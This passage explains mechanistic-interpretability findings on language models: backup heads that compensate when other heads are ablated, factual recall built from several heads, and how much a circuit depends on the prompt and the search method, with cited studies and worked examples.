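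The researchers tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the model's preference for the right verdict. They changed these neurons' activations in steps and, at each step, measured how much 81 later neurons and parts of heads contributed to the verdict.

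The contributions of 68 of the 81 parts changed roughly in proportion to the signal. If a part were a backup that switched on only when the main signal failed, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Of the 68, 52 moved against the signal, so they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the signal weakened. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others quite well. This is good evidence that much of what looks like repair is a response already present in the intact model. But the researchers had chosen parts whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so we can't assume that opposition is this common elsewhere.

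GPT-2 small's backup heads also responded gradually. They already contributed a little in the intact model, and they contributed more with each name mover head that Gong and colleagues removed.

Path patching can help separate different kinds of compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied "retrieval heads", which fetch information from earlier text, in Pythia-410M. Removing these heads made selected backup heads contribute more to the output. Cutting only the direct route from the retrieval heads to the later heads did not increase the backup heads' contribution, but it did increase that of copy suppression heads. The backup heads must therefore have responded to something that reached them by another route.

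An ablation therefore measures a head's net effect after the later layers have reacted. Direct logit attribution, which calculates a head's contribution directly from its output, measures the effect before they react. In the anti-erasure example, ablation gives 3 and direct logit attribution gives 10. Both results are correct, but researchers who each report only one may disagree about how important the same head is.

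### Facts assembled from many parts

Heads can also share the work by each supplying part of the evidence for an answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They split each head's direct effect on the logits by the token it came from, and found four sources of the answer "Italy":

- "subject heads" read from "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome
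- "relation heads" read from "country" and promote many countries
- "mixed heads" do both
- MLP layers promote many countries, without favouring the right one

Italy scores highest because the subject and the relation both add to its score. The researchers compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6 by starting at −1.5, adding 1 if it is divisible by 2, and adding another 1 if it is divisible by 3. A positive total means "yes". The total is 0.5 for 12, but −0.5 for both 4 and 9. Removing either test would lower the total for 12 to −0.5 and change the answer to "no".

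The relation heads also show how much patching results depend on the choice of prompts. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt about a different subject, performance didn't fall on average, which shows that the heads don't depend on the subject. Performance held up because both prompts ask for a country and the heads promote countries in both. Someone who ran only this experiment might wrongly conclude that the heads do nothing for the task.

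The name task has the same limitation. Researchers usually measure the margin between the scores of two names, which leaves out how the model predicts that a name should come next. A head that raised both scores equally would not change the margin.

Chughtai and colleagues originally chose factual recall to look for attention superposition. They had in mind two heads that together handle three tasks, A, B and C. Head X is active for tasks A and B, and head Y for tasks A and C:

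| Task | Head X adds | Head Y adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | A + 2B − 2C | A − 2B + 2C | 2A |
| **B** | A + 2B − 2C | nothing | A + 2B − 2C |
| **C** | nothing | A − 2B + 2C | A − 2B + 2C |

The right answer gets the highest score in every row. If we removed head Y during task A, the model would answer B, and we might conclude that Y's function is to suppress B. We would then miss its role in task C.

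This would require heads to activate depending on which fact the prompt asks for. Many subject heads didn't, and one still promoted "basketball" when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from. The researchers didn't find the superposition they were looking for, but they hadn't ruled it out elsewhere. They also didn't measure how important each of the four sources is, and their method doesn't show how later layers react.

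### How much the circuit depends on the prompt

A head that matters on one prompt might not matter on the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice questions and the name task, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated the importance of every head and MLP layer and kept the top 10 per cent. They defined a task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of its prompts. They did the same with single neurons, and repeated everything with a second way of estimating importance.

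| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% or 78.4% | 3.9% or 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 or 5.4 points | 29.4 or 26.8 points |

The same heads and layers appeared in a task's circuit from prompt to prompt, but removing that circuit damaged performance on the other tasks almost as much. Neurons were specific to their task but varied between prompts. If removing a set of heads and layers harms performance on a task, that is therefore weak evidence that the set is specialised for it.

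This is stronger evidence about MLP layers than about heads. In the two Gemma models, one estimation method produced circuits made up almost entirely of MLP layers, and removing a whole MLP layer is likely to harm many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, only three of which were heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the start of the text, and the other two attended to the relevant tokens in every task.

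The choice of method strongly affected which heads and layers were included in a circuit. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23 per cent of their combined heads and layers, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks shared 56 per cent.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, so the correct next word was the sixth. The researchers searched for circuits by testing single connections between parts of the model. They replaced what passes along a connection with its value from a prompt without the repetition, and dropped the connection if the predictions barely changed. They ran the search three times on each of five Pythia models for each of five word groups (four sorted by frequency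 and one mixed), which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits had quite different connections but did much the same thing. In the largest model, two runs on the same group of words shared about 39 per cent of their combined connections, and runs on different groups shared about 37 per cent. Connections found for only one group improved accuracy on the other groups 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own group. In all but the smallest model, connections shared by at least three of the five groups were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

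The two-head example suggests how this can happen. If the search tests A first, it drops A and has to keep B, and if it tests B first, it drops B and keeps A. The two circuits share no heads, yet both describe the same redundant mechanism.

The copying mechanism itself was stable, as the earlier results on induction heads suggested. All the groups of words had between 85 and 100 per cent of it in common. The study didn't examine whether a head uses different internal features for different words.

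The level of detail also affects whether a circuit seems complete. Researchers often keep everything a selected head writes, including what it sends along connections that the search dropped. In the largest model, this made the connections common to all groups look 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only those connections did. Showing that a set of heads is enough for a task therefore doesn't show how those heads work together.

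### Testing a claim about one head

Removing one head is informative if researchers also test it together with the heads that might replace it. They can't try every combination, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and almost half a million sets of three. Gong and colleagues' method avoids this by starting with a few heads already known to matter. With three name movers, it needs only 284 runs per set of prompts to check all 141 remaining heads. But it can miss a redundant pair if researchers don't already suspect either head.

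The prompts need to vary in ways that separate the proposed job from other explanations. Testing the digit-copying claim requires prompts with and without quotation marks, and patches that change only the digit. It also helps to measure the damage on unrelated text, as Gong and colleagues did, because disrupting an unrelated computation can harm the name task too. In their test, removing the name movers and the selected backup heads changed predictions on unrelated text less than removing randomly chosen heads did.

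Predicting the result in advance makes a patching test stronger. If a head copies the name it attends to, then patching its output from a prompt about "Anna" into a prompt about "Jerry" should make "Anna" more likely as well as making "Jerry" less likely. Almost any damage to the model could lower the score of "Jerry", but few other explanations predict a higher score for "Anna".

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applied this principle to its own method. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. Using ablation, they confirmed that the rules relied on different parts in six of the models. Before running the circuit search, they wrote down what would count as detecting the difference. The search met every criterion in all six models, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. This makes the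 search's failure to find such a difference between common and rare words more convincing. However, a small transformer with two clearly separate mechanisms is an easier case than a language model whose heads share several jobs.
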